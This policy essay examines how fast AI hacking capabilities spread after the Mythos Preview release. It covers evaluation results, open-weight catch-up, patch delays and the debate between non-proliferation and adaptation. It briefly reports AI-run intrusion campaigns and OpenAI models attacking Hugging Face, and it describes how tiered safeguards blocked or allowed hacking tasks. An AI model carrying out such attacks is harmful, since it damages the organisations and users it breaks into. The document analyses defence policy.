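Anthropic expected other companies to release models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, according to HaystackID. OpenAI seemed to do so within weeks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected.

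That conclusion was premature, because some of the early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic's partners had. A newer version tested by AISI completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The difference suggests that OpenAI was still behind by roughly four months of normal progress.

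Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. In May, 21 major organisations disclosed serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262 per cent above their 2025 average, but this may be because Anthropic and OpenAI were paying for far more searching. A startup reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than discovering it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Epoch thinks earlier models were already very good at this, and that Mythos Preview's main practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

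If Epoch is right, restricting Mythos Preview denied attackers a better way to exploit flaws, but they could still look for flaws with other models.

Open-weight models took longer to catch up.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Days since Glasswing began |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5, a closed model, completes the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts | 23 |
| 23 July | Kimi K3, soon to be open-weight, completes it in 1 of 10 | 107 |
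| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI later finds comparable to Mythos 5 | 211 |

Kimi K3 did not yet match the best American models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. K3.1 Pro did match them, at least on AISI's three newer networks, since Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had about seven months before anyone could download comparable hacking ability, near the short end of Anthropic's forecast for rival companies. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* had cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones.

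### Whether defenders finished first

Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws it found well before an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview, but most open-source maintainers did not finish in time. Two days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, nearly nine in ten of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them still had no known fix, and more than 31,000 other possible flaws had yet to be reviewed by outside firms.

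A released fix also protects only the users who install it. Attackers can study the fix to find the flaw it corrects, and an open-weight model has done this with security fixes for Firefox.

So far, attackers appear to have made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but we would also expect this if defenders had fixed the others in time. We can also infer little from this number about the flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

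Other researchers may be finding those flaws too. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to 1,670, though Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the duplicates may have built up over a longer period. VulnCheck argues that the longer Anthropic holds on to a flaw, the more likely someone else is to find it. If friendly researchers can find these flaws, attackers probably can too.

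Glasswing probably still left defenders better off than an immediate public release, which would have given attackers the model before maintainers had fixed anything. But the seven months helped companies with their own security staff much more than they helped volunteers.

### Lasting control or time to adapt

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat non-proliferation as a permanent part of national security. They want governments to track AI chips and stop smuggling, companies to protect their model weights, and safeguards to block malicious users. They aim these measures at terrorists and small pariah states, and rely on deterrence to restrain major rivals, with each country threatening to sabotage any other that tries to dominate through AI.

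Chips have been compared to uranium, which gave the states that controlled it a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But a bomb of a given design always needs the same amount of uranium, while a given AI capability needs fewer chips each year. To keep terrorists from that capability permanently, governments would have to track ever smaller groups of chips and prevent anyone from publishing the weights of a model that has it. Controlling chips is more realistic if governments aim to protect only the newest capabilities and accept that older ones will spread.

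Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments could permanently deny access to AI capabilities only with increasingly intrusive controls. She wants them instead to adapt during the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer".

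Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the same interval a "critical period". They want leading developers to warn governments about new dangers and supply defences before others catch up. They also think governments should be ready to restrict compute if a capability is inherently hard to defend against. They see adaptation as the normal response and would reserve denial for cases where adaptation would take too long.

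*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying their effects. To limit the harm from hacking, for example, prosecutors can deter attackers, software companies can patch their products, and hospitals can keep backups to recover quickly. Glasswing concentrated on patching, but backups would help even against a flaw that nobody has found yet.

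Sytsma suggests using the time to protect the inputs that turn an AI capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after capable models become common. This still restricts access, but at a later step than the model itself.

### Hacking and weapons that need scarce materials

Someone who wants to attack a computer network with a capable model needs few scarce inputs beyond the model and enough hardware to run it. Guarding later inputs therefore does little, and defenders have to make the target harder to break into. Woodward and Rogoyski are fairly optimistic that defenders can do this. In the AI-run campaigns seen so far, attackers got in through unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services, and the AI did not create a way into systems with sound basic security. Spreading a capability can also help defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face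 fought them off with the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder.

Adaptation still takes time, and Glasswing shows that the buffer can be too short without controls. A control that added even three months could let maintainers fix several hundred more flaws at their recent pace. In this case, export controls can complement Toner's approach by lengthening the buffer.

A few months' delay is unlikely to be enough to prepare for biological weapons, because a vaccine or treatment has to go through laboratory work and trials, whereas developers can patch software in weeks. However, an attacker with good instructions from a model still has to obtain the pathogen and handle it safely. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens and refuse dangerous orders. Nuclear weapons are easier still to guard against at the stage of obtaining materials, since an attacker has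 to physically acquire enriched uranium.

Sytsma's approach is therefore strongest for weapons that need physical materials. It fails if those materials become easy to get or an attacker finds a substitute. Gyroscopes were once a bottleneck for missile programmes, but satellite navigation reduced the need for good ones. Re-entry vehicles have remained difficult to make. A government that controls a later input has to keep checking that it is still a bottleneck.

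These defences also need funding. Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that monitoring how people use AI no longer works once anyone can run a capable model on local hardware. They propose taxing developers according to how much their models could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and spending the revenue on detection and prevention. Developers could reduce their tax by adding safeguards or building tools that help inspectors. They acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's contribution precisely. The tax would also depend on cooperation from the countries where open-weight developers are based, much as a supplier regime depends on cooperation from supplier countries.

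### What delay costs

Keeping a model from attackers also keeps it from many defenders. Even after the June expansion, only about 200 organisations were eligible to use Mythos Preview through Glasswing. HaystackID warned that those left out could fall behind on security and face higher insurance costs.

In October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals. The Hacker News describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 without special access and 46 at the basic level, which is for work such as analysing malware. At the next level, for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Organisations that cannot get that level of access may be unable to test their systems with an attacker's methods.

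Countries can lose access as well. When the June 2026 order cut off access to Anthropic's two best models, allied governments and businesses had no warning and no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that other countries now depend on a privilege that Washington can withdraw within days. American drone makers lost sales because of export restraint, as buyers turned to other countries.

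Restrictions also give power to whoever decides who gets access. Anthropic chose which companies could use Mythos Preview first, and most were large American ones. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and could gain an advantage over competitors. AISI and a few other outside testers could examine the model, but most researchers could not. Schneier objected that Anthropic expected the public to trust its results without the details. Heim and Pilz note that an early leader can sometimes keep its market position even after others match its technology.

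Hendrycks and colleagues warn of the same problem among states, where a country with sole possession of far superior AI could dominate all the others. A restriction that keeps AI from terrorists could make that outcome more likely if it also keeps other governments from developing or using AI.

These drawbacks grow the longer a restriction lasts, but its benefits depend on how fast defenders can work. Many open-source projects would have been helped more by paying more people to write and check fixes than by keeping Mythos Preview private for another month.
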